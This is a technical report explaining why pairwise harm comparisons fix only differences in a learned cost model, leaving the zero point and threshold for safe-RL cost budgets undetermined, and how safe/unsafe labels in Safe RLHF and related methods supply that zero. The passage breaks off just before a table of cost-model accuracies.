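# Pairwise safety comparisons and the missing threshold for cost constraints

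## What does a safety comparison say, and what does a cost budget need?

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a language model acts, and a reward function scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score, called the cost, which measures harm, and sets a limit that the cost must not exceed.

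Sometimes an engineer can define the cost directly, for example by counting a robot's collisions. But often there is no formula, as with how harmful a paragraph of advice is or how uncomfortable a swerve felt to the passenger. Researchers then show people two behaviours, ask which is more harmful, and train a neural network on the answers. This network, the cost model c, gives each behaviour a number, and a higher number means more harm.

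A comparison establishes that one behaviour is worse than another, but both might be fine, or both terrible. This becomes a problem when setting a limit on the cost model's output, because that requires deciding how bad is too bad.

### How comparisons become costs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons, though the comparisons were about preference rather than harm. Contractors watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and then picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

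Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently, especially on the robot tasks. On those tasks, training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores, even when a program supplied the exact score of every clip, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. Neither kind of data was consistently better on the Atari games.

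In search engine research, too, human assessors agree more when they say which of two documents is more relevant than when they grade each document alone, according to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025). This may not hold for AI raters. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added distracting features to responses that language models then judged. The distractions flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

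*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied comparisons of harm to language models (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses, drawn from three to six per prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two judgements can conflict. For a prompt such as "How to become a serial killer", a thorough answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. Workers also agreed more often when they judged the two separately, on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, against 61.7% when a single judgement had to cover both. The same workers also marked each response as safe or unsafe, which a comparison alone does not show.

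Agreement of two in three still leaves a lot of disagreement, and the usual statistical model puts it to use. The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the probability that a person judges y₁ the more harmful is

σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ equals 0.5 when the two costs are equal and approaches 1 as the first rises further above the second. The formula depends only on the difference between the costs.

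Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about raters that this requires. Each response has a true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks the response that seems higher. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. (A normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model, in which the same percentages imply somewhat different gaps.) The scale of the costs therefore comes from disagreement among raters. If 73% of raters call y₁ worse, the gap is 1, and if 88% do, it is 2. If raters were unanimous about every pair, the data would yield only an order, and the fitted gaps would grow without bound.

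To train the cost model, researchers minimise the ranking loss,

−log σ(cost of the more harmful item − cost of the less harmful item),

averaged over all the pairs. A gap of 1 in the direction that the rater chose gives a loss of 0.31, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction gives 1.31, so training pushes the costs towards the order that people reported. The network also has to generalise a good deal. Sun and colleagues contrast a public chatbot league table, with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with ordinary reward modelling, where a given response typically takes part in a single comparison. Its cost then depends heavily on what the network has learned from similar text.

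For a robot, people compare trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses the cost model to score every step, adds up each trajectory's scores with a discount on later steps, and puts the two totals into the same formula.

### Four responses to one prompt

A small example will make this concrete. It is invented, costs included, and the arithmetic comes from the formula above rather than from any experiment. A user asks a chatbot for help with something dangerous. Response A refuses. Response B gives general safety information. Response C gives part of the harmful instructions, and D gives all of them. Suppose the cost rises by 1 from A to B, by 1 from B to C, and by 2 from C to D. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts these answers:

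| Pair | Gap in cost | Probability that a rater calls the second response more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.73 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.73 |
| A, C | 2 | 0.88 |
| C, D | 2 | 0.88 |
| B, D | 3 | 0.95 |
| A, D | 4 | 0.98 |

Many sets of costs have these gaps. Here are two:

| Response | First costs | Second costs |
|---|---|---|
| A (refuses) | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| B (general safety information) | −0.5 | −2.5 |
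| C (partial harmful instructions) | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| D (full harmful instructions) | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Each number in the last column is 2 lower than the number beside it, so all six gaps are the same in both columns, and so are the six probabilities and the ranking loss. Asking a thousand more people to compare these four responses would not help to choose between the columns.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues noted that this freedom left the position of the rewards "underdetermined", so they shifted the rewards to have an average of zero. That was harmless because an agent that only maximises reward on episodes of fixed length behaves the same if every reward goes up by 2, but adding 2 to every cost can change the behaviour of an agent with a cost budget.

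### What a budget adds

The standard setting for a limit on cost is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced a widely used algorithm for such problems, defines the constrained version by adding one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost the problem is to

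maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ,

where π is the policy, R(π) its expected total reward, C(π) its expected total cost, and τ the threshold.

For a robot, the expectation is an average over trajectories. Suppose a robot crossing a room incurs a cost of 1 for every step during which it touches an obstacle. A threshold of 5 allows an average of five such steps per run. For a language model, a run is a single response, and C(π) is the average of c(x, y) over the prompts and the model's responses to them. Dai and colleagues assign the whole cost to the last token, the final fragment of text in the response.

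Notation varies enough to cause mistakes. In this report, τ is always the threshold, a higher cost means more harm, and the constraint is that cost be at most τ. Many papers use τ for a trajectory and call the threshold d. *Safe RLHF* requires the average cost plus d to be at most 0, so the threshold is −d, and raising d tightens the constraint, whereas in most other papers it would loosen it. Dai and colleagues set −d to 0 in the first of their three rounds of training and to −3 in the second and third.

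An expected-cost constraint limits an average. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) states that, in control tasks, the budget applies to the expected cost of an episode, not the cost at every state. A per-response constraint is stricter because every response the policy can produce must have a cost of at most τ. Dai and colleagues began with the per-response version because they wanted a model whose answers are all harmless. They then replaced it with the average because it is hard to guarantee the safety of every possible response with reinforcement learning. The same choice arises in robotics. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven formulations, including one that requires the total cost of a run to stay under the threshold with probability 1 and another that requires the same of the cost at each step.

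With a threshold of 0 on the cost of each response, the first set of costs rules out C and D. The second set rules out only D, so the chatbot may give partial instructions for something dangerous, even though the raters' answers are the same in both cases.

The average version is looser in both columns. If a policy either refuses or gives the full instructions (D), its average under the first costs is −1.5 plus 4 times the share of D, which stays at or below 0 as long as D makes up no more than 37.5% of responses. Under the second costs, the limit is 87.5%. The negative cost of a refusal offsets the positive cost of a disaster, so a column with lower costs allows more disasters under the same limit on the average.

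Hand-written costs mostly avoid this. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues assume costs between 0 and 1 and note that their theory depends on costs not being negative. If the cost is 1 for each visit to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, an expected total of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of runs contain any such visit, and good behaviour elsewhere cannot offset a visit. A total of 0 means that nothing bad happened, but a cost model that has learned only from comparisons has no such zero. Li and colleagues point out that constraints in safe reinforcement learning depend on expected cost, which needs absolute values, and that two cost distributions that rank every trajectory identically can have different expectations.

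### How the threshold reaches the policy

Most of these systems solve the constrained problem with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty:

maximise over π, and minimise over λ ≥ 0: R(π) − λ(C(π) − τ).

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Training alternates between two steps. In one, the algorithm holds λ fixed and improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost. In the other, it measures the policy's average cost and updates the multiplier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update in its common form:

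new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (average cost − τ)).

If the policy is over budget, λ rises and harm weighs more heavily in the next round. If it is under budget, λ falls and the policy can pursue reward more freely. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies nearly the same rule to underwater vehicles, with average power as the cost. For each vehicle and task, the multiplier settles at the value that keeps power within budget with the least loss of performance. A power budget is easy to state because power has a natural zero and a unit.

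Dai and colleagues apply the update to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, and estimate the average cost from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. So the level of those outputs, which comparisons do not determine, directly affects λ, the weight on harm. Suppose that early in training the chatbot gives A, B, C and D equally often. Its average cost is 0.25 under the first set of costs and −1.75 under the second. With a threshold of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the common update raises λ by 0.025 in the first case and lowers it by 0.175 in the second (or to 0, if λ was below 0.175). With the same chatbot and raters, the weight on harm therefore starts to rise in one training run and fall in the other.

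The multiplier λ poses practical difficulties even when the threshold is not in dispute. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the usual update behaves like an integral controller, which reacts to accumulated past error. It therefore overshoots and oscillates, and the agent breaks the constraint during training. The paper adds terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change. The starting value also matters. According to the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a high initial λ makes exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing its task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. Better control engineering can reduce these problems of reaching the threshold, but it cannot determine where the threshold should be.

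With λ fixed, the difference between the two columns disappears. Lowering every cost by 2 adds 2λ to the objective for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The threshold τ doesn't change the best policy either, because λτ is also a constant. It affects the policy only when it is used to adjust λ. One could therefore drop the threshold and choose λ by hand. Dai and colleagues tried this with seven values of λ between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, values of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. The moderate values, 1 and 2, still did worse than an adjustable λ.

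Comparisons of harm do not supply the right weight, λ, either. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of responses can systematically find the model that people like best, because these comparisons cannot settle trade-offs such as whether to correct a fact on one prompt or improve the style on another. Their theorem concerns the quality of responses across prompts, not reward against cost, but choosing λ is also a trade-off. A rater who says that D is more harmful than C has not said how much helpfulness is worth giving up to avoid either.

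## What do comparisons leave undetermined?

In the four-response example, lowering every cost by 2 changed none of the predicted answers. The same is true of any set of comparisons and any constant. Add a to every cost, and for any two responses

(c(x, y₁) + a) − (c(x, y₂) + a) = c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂).

Every answer therefore has the same probability as before, so the likelihood of the whole dataset, which is the product of these probabilities, stays the same, as does the ranking loss. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make the same point for preference scores in general, which the data determine only up to a constant shift.

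### A separate zero for every prompt

The ambiguity is much larger when raters compare only responses to the same prompt, as they usually do. A prompt offset b(x), which can be any function of the prompt, can then be added to c(x, y) without changing any comparison, because it cancels just as a did. With 10,000 prompts, the comparisons leave at least 10,000 numbers undetermined. A cost model could rate every answer to a question about soup as more harmful than every answer to a question about nerve gas and still fit the data perfectly.

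A trained network outputs a specific number for each response, so it has an offset for each prompt, but it didn't learn that offset from the raters. The last layer of a typical network adds a single number, the bias, to every output. Raising the bias raises both costs in a pair equally and doesn't change the ranking loss, so gradient descent on this loss alone leaves the bias at its starting value. The offsets of individual prompts do move during training, as a side effect of fitting the gaps, because the same weights produce both.

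The undetermined offset causes trouble even without a constraint. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studies ensembles, in which several reward models score the same response and the trainer uses an order statistic, such as the lowest or median score. If each model has its own offset for the prompt, the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest offset. The paper calls such statistics meaningless unless the trainer removes the offsets first.

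Sun and colleagues found no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, and argue that cross-prompt comparisons can train better reward models. Such comparisons would also help give costs for different prompts a common zero. If each response is a dot and a line joins any two that raters have compared, fixing one cost in a connected group fixes all the others, so each group has one free constant. Same-prompt comparisons produce at least one group per prompt, and more if the pairs within a prompt don't all connect. Enough cross-prompt comparisons merge everything into one group, leaving a single constant that further comparisons can't remove.

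### Runs of different lengths

For a robot, the cost model assigns a cost to each step and adds up the costs. If the cost of every step rises by k, the total for a run of T steps rises by kT or, with a discount factor γ on later steps, by k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Two runs of equal length rise by the same amount, so comparing them can't determine k. If the lengths differ, the gap between the totals changes, so raters' answers can distinguish the original costs from the raised ones. For example, suppose a 10-step run has a total cost of 3 and a 15-step run has a total cost of 2, without discounting. The model predicts that 73% of raters will call the first run more harmful. Adding 0.2 to every step makes both totals 5, and the prediction drops to 50%.

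That inference relies on raters adding up harm the way the formula does. A rater who judges a run by its worst moment will call a long, mildly unpleasant run no worse than a short one, and the fitted cost of a step will wrongly reflect this habit.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly what unlimited comparisons leave undetermined. The paper is about rewards, but the same mathematics applies to costs. If people compare complete runs that begin in a starting state, the comparisons mainly leave open a transformation called potential shaping, along with the costs of any steps that no run can reach. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the cost of each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over a discounted run, each later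 state's number is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(starting state) remains. If all starting states have the same Φ, every run's total cost changes by the same amount and no comparison changes.

The simplest case is a constant added to the cost of the first step of every run. Comparing runs of different lengths can reveal a constant added to every step, but not one added only to the first, because that raises every run's total by the same amount. The prompt offset is a constant of this second kind. A prompt is the starting state of a language model's run, and since raters never compare runs from different prompts, each prompt can have its own constant.

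Skalse and colleagues also give a test for whether data are good enough for a purpose. Any change to the reward that can't be detected from the data must leave the result unchanged. Noisy comparisons of complete runs pass this test if the purpose is to find the policy with the highest expected reward in the environment that the data came from. They fail it if the purpose is to find policies that meet a cost limit. Adding 1 to the cost of every run can't be detected from the comparisons, but it raises every policy's expected cost by 1 while the limit stays the same, so some policies that met the limit may now exceed it.

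One kind of comparison does reveal where zero lies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare fragments of runs, of any length and from any point, their answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The fragments may include an empty one, which has no steps and therefore a total of 0 by definition. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment shows whether the step's cost is positive. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, would judge whether this second of driving was worse than no driving at all. That is really a judgement of a single item, and it's doubtful that people would make it consistently. The proof also assumes unlimited data and exactly the right pattern of noise in the answers, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on both.

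### Where the scale comes from

Adding 2 to every cost leaves the gaps between costs unchanged, but multiplying every cost by 2 widens them and so raises the predicted agreement among raters. Comparisons can therefore determine the scale of the costs, if the Bradley-Terry model describes the noise in raters' choices correctly.

The unit of the fitted costs depends on how noisy the raters are. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, the probability that a rater judges one response safer than another depends on the gap between the two costs divided by the spread of the noise, and the fitted costs are already divided by that spread. If a second pool of raters is twice as noisy as the first, the same responses get costs half as far apart. A pair with 73% agreement in the first pool would have 62% in the second, and its fitted gap would be 0.5 instead of 1.

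If something other than the comparisons has fixed the zero, a threshold of 0 allows the same policies under either pool of raters, because halving every cost doesn't change the sign of an average. Other thresholds do depend on the pool. Dai and colleagues used −3 in their later rounds of training. A response with a cost of −4 meets that limit, but with the noisier raters its cost would be −2, which is above the limit.

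If raters never disagree, the fitted gaps grow without bound, because once all the pairs are in the right order, widening the gaps always lowers the ranking loss. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it never reaches 0. Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, noisy comparisons contain more information than noiseless ones, because only the noise shows how large a gap is.

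Ordinary training data often look like perfect agreement because a response typically takes part in a single comparison, so most pairs have only one rater's answer. A network flexible enough to memorise every answer could push all the cost gaps towards infinity, even where a second rater would have disagreed. In practice the gaps stay finite because the network must use the same weights for similar pairs with opposite answers, and because training stops after a limited number of steps. The size of the costs therefore depends on the network and the length of training as well as on the raters.

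The Bradley-Terry model may also be wrong. Suppose raters' answers imply a cost gap of 1 from A to B and 1 from B to C, but 3 from A to C. No set of costs fits all three gaps. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimizing the ranking loss then gives the costs whose predicted answers are closest to the real ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. A dataset with many A–C pairs would thus spread the three costs further apart than one with few, even if the raters were the same.

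### How a penalty picks a zero

Researchers often add a penalty to the loss to keep a network's outputs from growing too large. The L2 penalty is η times the sum of the squared costs, where η is a small positive number. It keeps the gaps between costs finite and also sets a zero point.

Adding a constant a to all n costs in the training set leaves the ranking loss unchanged and makes the penalty η Σ(cᵢ + a)². The penalty's slope in a is 2η Σ(cᵢ + a), which is zero when a equals minus the average cost. So if the network can shift all its outputs together, the average cost of the training set is exactly 0 at the optimum. Any positive η gives the same zero point, because nothing else in the loss depends on a. If the network can also shift the costs for each prompt separately, the average for each prompt is 0.

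The following invented example has one pair of responses for each of two prompts and a penalty too weak to change the gaps noticeably.

| Prompt | Response | Gap within the pair | Cost after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make soup? | Ordinary recipe | 1 | −0.5 |
| How do I make soup? | Recipe with too much salt | 1 | 0.5 |
| How do I make a weapon? | Partial instructions | 2 | −1 |
| How do I make a weapon? | Full instructions | 2 | 1 |

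Each pair has its midpoint at 0, whatever it contains, so a per-response threshold of 0 forbids the higher-cost response in each pair and allows the other. This forbids the salty soup and allows partial instructions for a weapon. The threshold treats half of all responses as acceptable, although the cost model was never given that information.

*Helping or Herding?* removes the freedom to choose an offset by penalising the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards 0. This works for an ensemble, where the models only have to share a convention, but a safety limit requires a zero point tied to harm.

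The L2 penalty also affects the scale. For a single pair on which all raters agree, the best gap g solves σ(−g) = ηg, where η is the penalty strength. The gap is about 1.6 with η = 0.1 and about 3.4 with η = 0.01. Reducing the penalty this much to get a better fit roughly doubles the scale of the costs, so a threshold of −3 no longer imposes the same constraint.

Bayesian versions of the model do something similar by placing a prior distribution, often a Gaussian, on the strength of each item. A Gaussian prior centred on 0 has the same effect on the best-fitting strengths as an L2 penalty. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) applies such a model to essay grading, where assessors pick the better of two essays instead of giving marks. The goal is to rank the essays, so it doesn't matter where the zero is. An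 exam board that wanted a pass mark from the same data would still have to decide which essays deserve to pass.

One zero looks more natural than these, but it depends on which other responses are in the data. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which the winner and loser of each pair come independently from two distributions. The Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, and one valid score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. For harm, a cost of 0 would mean that a response is equally likely to be the more harmful or the less harmful item in a pair. If all the other responses to a prompt are much worse, a harmful response will usually be the less harmful of its pair and get a negative cost.

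### No harm and acceptable harm

Two numbers are still missing. The origin is the cost that corresponds to no harm, and the limit is the most harm someone is willing to accept. For the robot that touches obstacles, the origin is 0 steps by definition, but someone has to choose the limit, such as 5 steps. A hospital might choose a lower limit than a warehouse.

Adding the same constant to every cost and to the limit τ doesn't change which policies are permitted, so a constraint can be set without knowing the origin, as long as τ's position among the costs is known. For example, someone can set the limit for a prompt by choosing the worst response they would allow, without deciding where harm begins. The origin is needed when the limit is a proportion, such as half the harm done by the current model, because adding a constant changes ratios. Costs of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 2, but adding 1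 to both makes the ratio 1.67.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues set zero cost at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Zero is therefore closer to a limit on acceptable harm than to the absence of harm, and a mildly harmful response that raters still call safe should have a negative cost.

Psychologists faced the problem of a missing origin long before anyone trained a cost model. They used comparative judgements to build scales of how much people valued things, but the scales had no zero, so psychologists couldn't tell whether a person liked an item or only disliked it less than the others. In 1957 Thurstone and Jones proposed a "rational origin", which they obtained by having people compare bundles of items with single items. Böckenholt returned to the problem in 2004.

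The idea carries over to harm. Suppose the fitted costs are the true ones plus an unknown constant a. For two harms i and j, and a response that contains both,

fitted cost of i = true cost of i + a,
fitted cost of j = true cost of j + a,
fitted cost of both = true cost of i + true cost of j + a.

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves a. If revealing someone's address has a fitted cost of 2, insulting them 3, and doing both 4, then a = 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. Subtracting a from each fitted cost gives true costs of 1, 2 and 3. A harmless response would have a fitted cost of 1.

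This works only if harms add up, and often they don't. Half the instructions for a poison may be useless while both halves together are deadly. A second insult may add little to the first. If the true cost of both harms together in the example were 5 instead of 3, their fitted cost would be 6 and the calculation would give a = −1. The true costs of the individual harms would then appear to be 3 and 4 instead of 1 and 2. The robot results depend on the same assumption, since a longer fragment consists of several steps and its cost is the sum of theirs.

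Unlike bundles, gambles don't help determine the origin of the cost scale. Skalse and colleagues show that even perfectly consistent choices between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of full instructions versus certain partial instructions, leave both the origin and the scale undetermined. A lottery averages the costs of its outcomes, so adding a constant to every outcome's cost shifts every lottery's average by the same constant. A bundle of two outcomes adds their costs, so the constant is counted twice and can be detected.

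Even an exact zero point for the cost scale doesn't determine how much cost to allow. An engineer who knows that the true costs are 1, 2 and 3 on this invented scale can tell that the insult is twice as harmful as revealing the address, but not whether a chatbot may ever do either.

### Where Primal-Dual DPO gets its zero

Some papers nonetheless train on comparisons of harm and then require an average cost of at most 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) does this and proves that its method comes close to satisfying the constraint. If comparisons can't determine what level of harm has a cost of 0, the proof must rely on other information or an assumption that does.

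Their method builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO maximises reward minus β times a penalty for straying from the reference model. The best policy π for a reward r then satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, its term is a prompt offset, and it cancels in any comparison of two responses to that prompt. DPO can ignore it for exactly the reason that comparisons can't reveal it.

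Du and colleagues extend this to reward minus λ times cost. They prove that, for a fixed λ, their training objective has the same optimal policies as fitting reward and cost models first and then optimising the policy against them. This step needs only comparisons, but updating λ also requires a zero point on the cost scale.

To update λ, the algorithm collects different data. It draws responses from the current policy and asks several annotators whether each one is safe. Du and colleagues assume that an annotator calls a response unsafe with probability σ(c(x, y)), where c is now the true cost. A cost of 0 therefore means half of the annotators would call the response unsafe. The algorithm converts the share p of "unsafe" answers back into a cost with the formula log(p / (1 − p)), so three "unsafe" answers out of four give a cost of about 1.1. It then averages the costs over the responses.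 In the theory, the zero point of the cost scale thus comes from yes/no judgements. Du and colleagues set the limit to 0 only "for simplicity".

The assumption locates a zero and also puts comparisons and safety labels on the same scale. If 73% of raters call one response more harmful than another, the gap between the two is 1. If raters also call the milder response unsafe half the time, the assumption implies that they call the worse one unsafe 73% of the time. Researchers could check this by collecting both comparisons and labels for the same responses. If people are noisier in one task than in the other, the percentages won't match.

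The guarantee also needs a very large number of labels. When all the annotators agree, p is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an infinite cost. The proof avoids this by assuming enough annotators per response. If costs can range from −5 to 5, the paper's error bound is finite and positive only when the number of answers about each response is more than 22,000 times a logarithm that grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. Du and colleagues don't report this figure, which is calculated here from their bound.

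Another step in the proof bounds the error in each individual cost learned from comparisons, though the final guarantee seems not to need individual costs. Comparisons determine only differences between costs. The bound contains a regularisation constant γ, and with γ fixed, no number of same-prompt comparisons can shrink it to zero. But the errors enter the argument twice with opposite signs, once for the trained policy and once for the best one, so an offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels. A proof about differences would probably be tighter.

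The theory needs some policy to have an average cost below 0. Du and colleagues find this reasonable because a model could refuse harmful requests. That is plausible if the data include safety labels, since annotators would rarely call a refusal unsafe. But it would be impossible to check from comparisons alone, because adding a large enough constant to every cost puts even the refusals above 0 without changing any comparison. Du and colleagues also list an assumption for a rival method, SafeDPO, that for every prompt the reference model can produce some response with a cost of at most 0. This assumption would be impossible to check from comparisons alone for the same reason.

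Du and colleagues did not collect labels during training in their experiments because doing so is expensive. One version of their method fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it has no threshold. The other estimates the average cost with a cost model that Dai and colleagues released, and uses a threshold of 1.495 instead of 0. Du and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

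## How do safe/unsafe labels fix the zero point?

Du and colleagues ran their experiments with a cost model that Dai and colleagues had trained on both harm comparisons and safe/unsafe labels. The labels set the zero point, which comparisons alone leave undetermined.

### Labelling against a list of harms

The annotation had two stages. In the first, a worker read a prompt with one response and checked them against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and child abuse. The response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. In the second, workers compared responses for harmlessness and helpfulness. Since every response had its own label, a pair could contain two safe responses or two unsafe ones.

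The zero point therefore depends on what the list includes. Besides violence and theft, it covers controversial topics and politics, so a blunt opinion about an election may count as unsafe. If the researchers dropped that category, some labels would change from unsafe to safe and the zero point would move, even if every comparison stayed the same. The label also doesn't record how serious a risk is or how many categories apply.

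Dai and colleagues kept about 70 of 200 candidate workers, and each worker they kept had matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time. The researchers also rechecked at least a tenth of each batch of work and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. These checks make the labels more consistent, but they also mean the research team largely drew the line between safe and unsafe.

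### Three terms for each pair

Let y₁ be the more harmful response in a pair and y₂ the less harmful one. Their labels s₁ and s₂ are +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂)).

The first term is the ranking loss, and the other two are label losses. An unsafe response adds a label loss of 0.13 if its cost is 2, but 2.13 if its cost is −2. Adding the same constant to both responses' costs changes the label losses but not the ranking loss.

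In the invented four-response example, suppose workers label the refusal (A) and the general safety information (B) safe, and the partial and full instructions (C and D) unsafe. These labels are enough to choose between the two sets of costs, which the comparisons could not distinguish.

| Response | Label | Label loss, first costs | Label loss, second costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.201 | 0.030 |
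| B | safe | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| C | unsafe | 0.474 | 1.701 |
| D | unsafe | 0.079 | 0.474 |
| Total | | 1.228 | 2.284 |

The second costs do worse almost entirely because of C, which they place at −1.5 despite its unsafe label.

Neither column is quite the best fit. If every cost must shift by the same amount, so that the gaps between them stay fixed, calculus shows that the best shift makes the values of σ(c), summed over all the responses, equal the number of unsafe labels. Under the first costs the sum is 2.11 and there are two unsafe labels, so lowering every cost by about 0.15 would improve the fit slightly. In real training the gaps can change too, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) disputes that the labels always prevail over the comparisons.

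### A label as a comparison

Dai and colleagues show that a label can itself count as a comparison. Imagine, for each prompt, a response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of 0. Calling y unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than y₀, which under the Bradley-Terry model has probability

σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y₀)) = σ(c(x, y)).

Labeling y safe means judging it less harmful than y₀, a hypothetical response with zero cost, and this judgment has probability σ(−c(x, y)). If s is +1 for an unsafe label and −1 for a safe one, either label has probability σ(s · c(x, y)), and the label loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The whole cost model is therefore a Bradley-Terry model with extra pairs that compare responses with y₀, and nobody has to write y₀ or even know what it would look like.

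In the earlier picture of responses as dots joined by comparisons, each label adds a line from a response to a dot whose cost is 0, so no free constant remains.

Giving y₀ a cost of 0 on every prompt is a convention and cannot be tested against data. If workers are stricter about medical advice than about jokes, the model still puts the boundary between safe and unsafe at 0 for both. A cost of 1 is then a distance past the boundary for that kind of prompt, so it may represent different amounts of harm for medical advice and for jokes.

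The technique of placing an imagined item at the boundary predates chatbots. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2008) used it in *Multilabel Classification via Calibrated Label Ranking* to assign topics to documents. Existing methods could rank topics by how well they fitted a document, but could not determine where the relevant ones ended. Fürnkranz and colleagues added an artificial topic to the list. Relevant topics should rank above it and irrelevant ones below, so its position in the predicted ranking marks the cutoff between them.

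The method trains a separate classifier for every pair of topics and combines their results by voting. The classifiers that compare a real topic with the artificial one are equivalent to ordinary yes/no classifiers that decide whether the topic is relevant, provided the learning algorithm treats the two answers symmetrically. The other classifiers still help because their votes can outweigh a mistake by a yes/no classifier. On four tasks involving text, images and genes, the combined method compared favourably with yes/no classifiers alone.

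In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators who see several responses either pick the best one or reject them all. Rejection has a reward of 0, so zero marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. A response's reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often people choose it and how often they reject everything, so a reward of 1 means they choose it about 2.7 times as often. Rho and Lee expect the standard to vary with the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in creative writing but not in a factual answer.

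They used this zero to decide when a chatbot should stop generating candidates and when it should give up. On a task based on film reviews, the stricter version let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses than the usual method of generating many and returning the highest-scoring one. But the option to reject everything gives less information than separate labels, because an annotator who picks a winner hasn't said whether the losing responses were also acceptable.

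Rho and Lee also warn against rebalancing the data, a common step when one answer is rare. They show, using a 1977 result about choice models, that rebalancing shifts the zero point. The same formula applies to safe/unsafe labels. Suppose 20% of the labels are "unsafe" and a researcher resamples the data until half of them are. Every cost then rises by log 4, or about 1.4, and the ranking loss does not counteract this shift. As a result, a response that only one rater in five calls unsafe moves up to the boundary.

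A single boundary may not be enough if raters disagree more about some responses than about others. Suppose raters' perceptions of harm follow a normal distribution and 84% of them call a response unsafe. Its mean cost could be 1 with a standard deviation of 1, or 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A second boundary, say "seriously unsafe" at a cost of 2, would separate the two cases, because 16% of raters would place the response above it in the first case and 50% in the second. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two such boundaries, called anchors, to a reward model that predicts both a mean and a standard deviation. In a simulation with known true values, the two-anchor model performed best overall at predicting preferences and recovering the means and standard deviations.

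### How accurate the cost model was

In 2023, Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, on responses from the latest version of their chatbot. They also trained a unified model on data from all three rounds. The accuracies on test data were:

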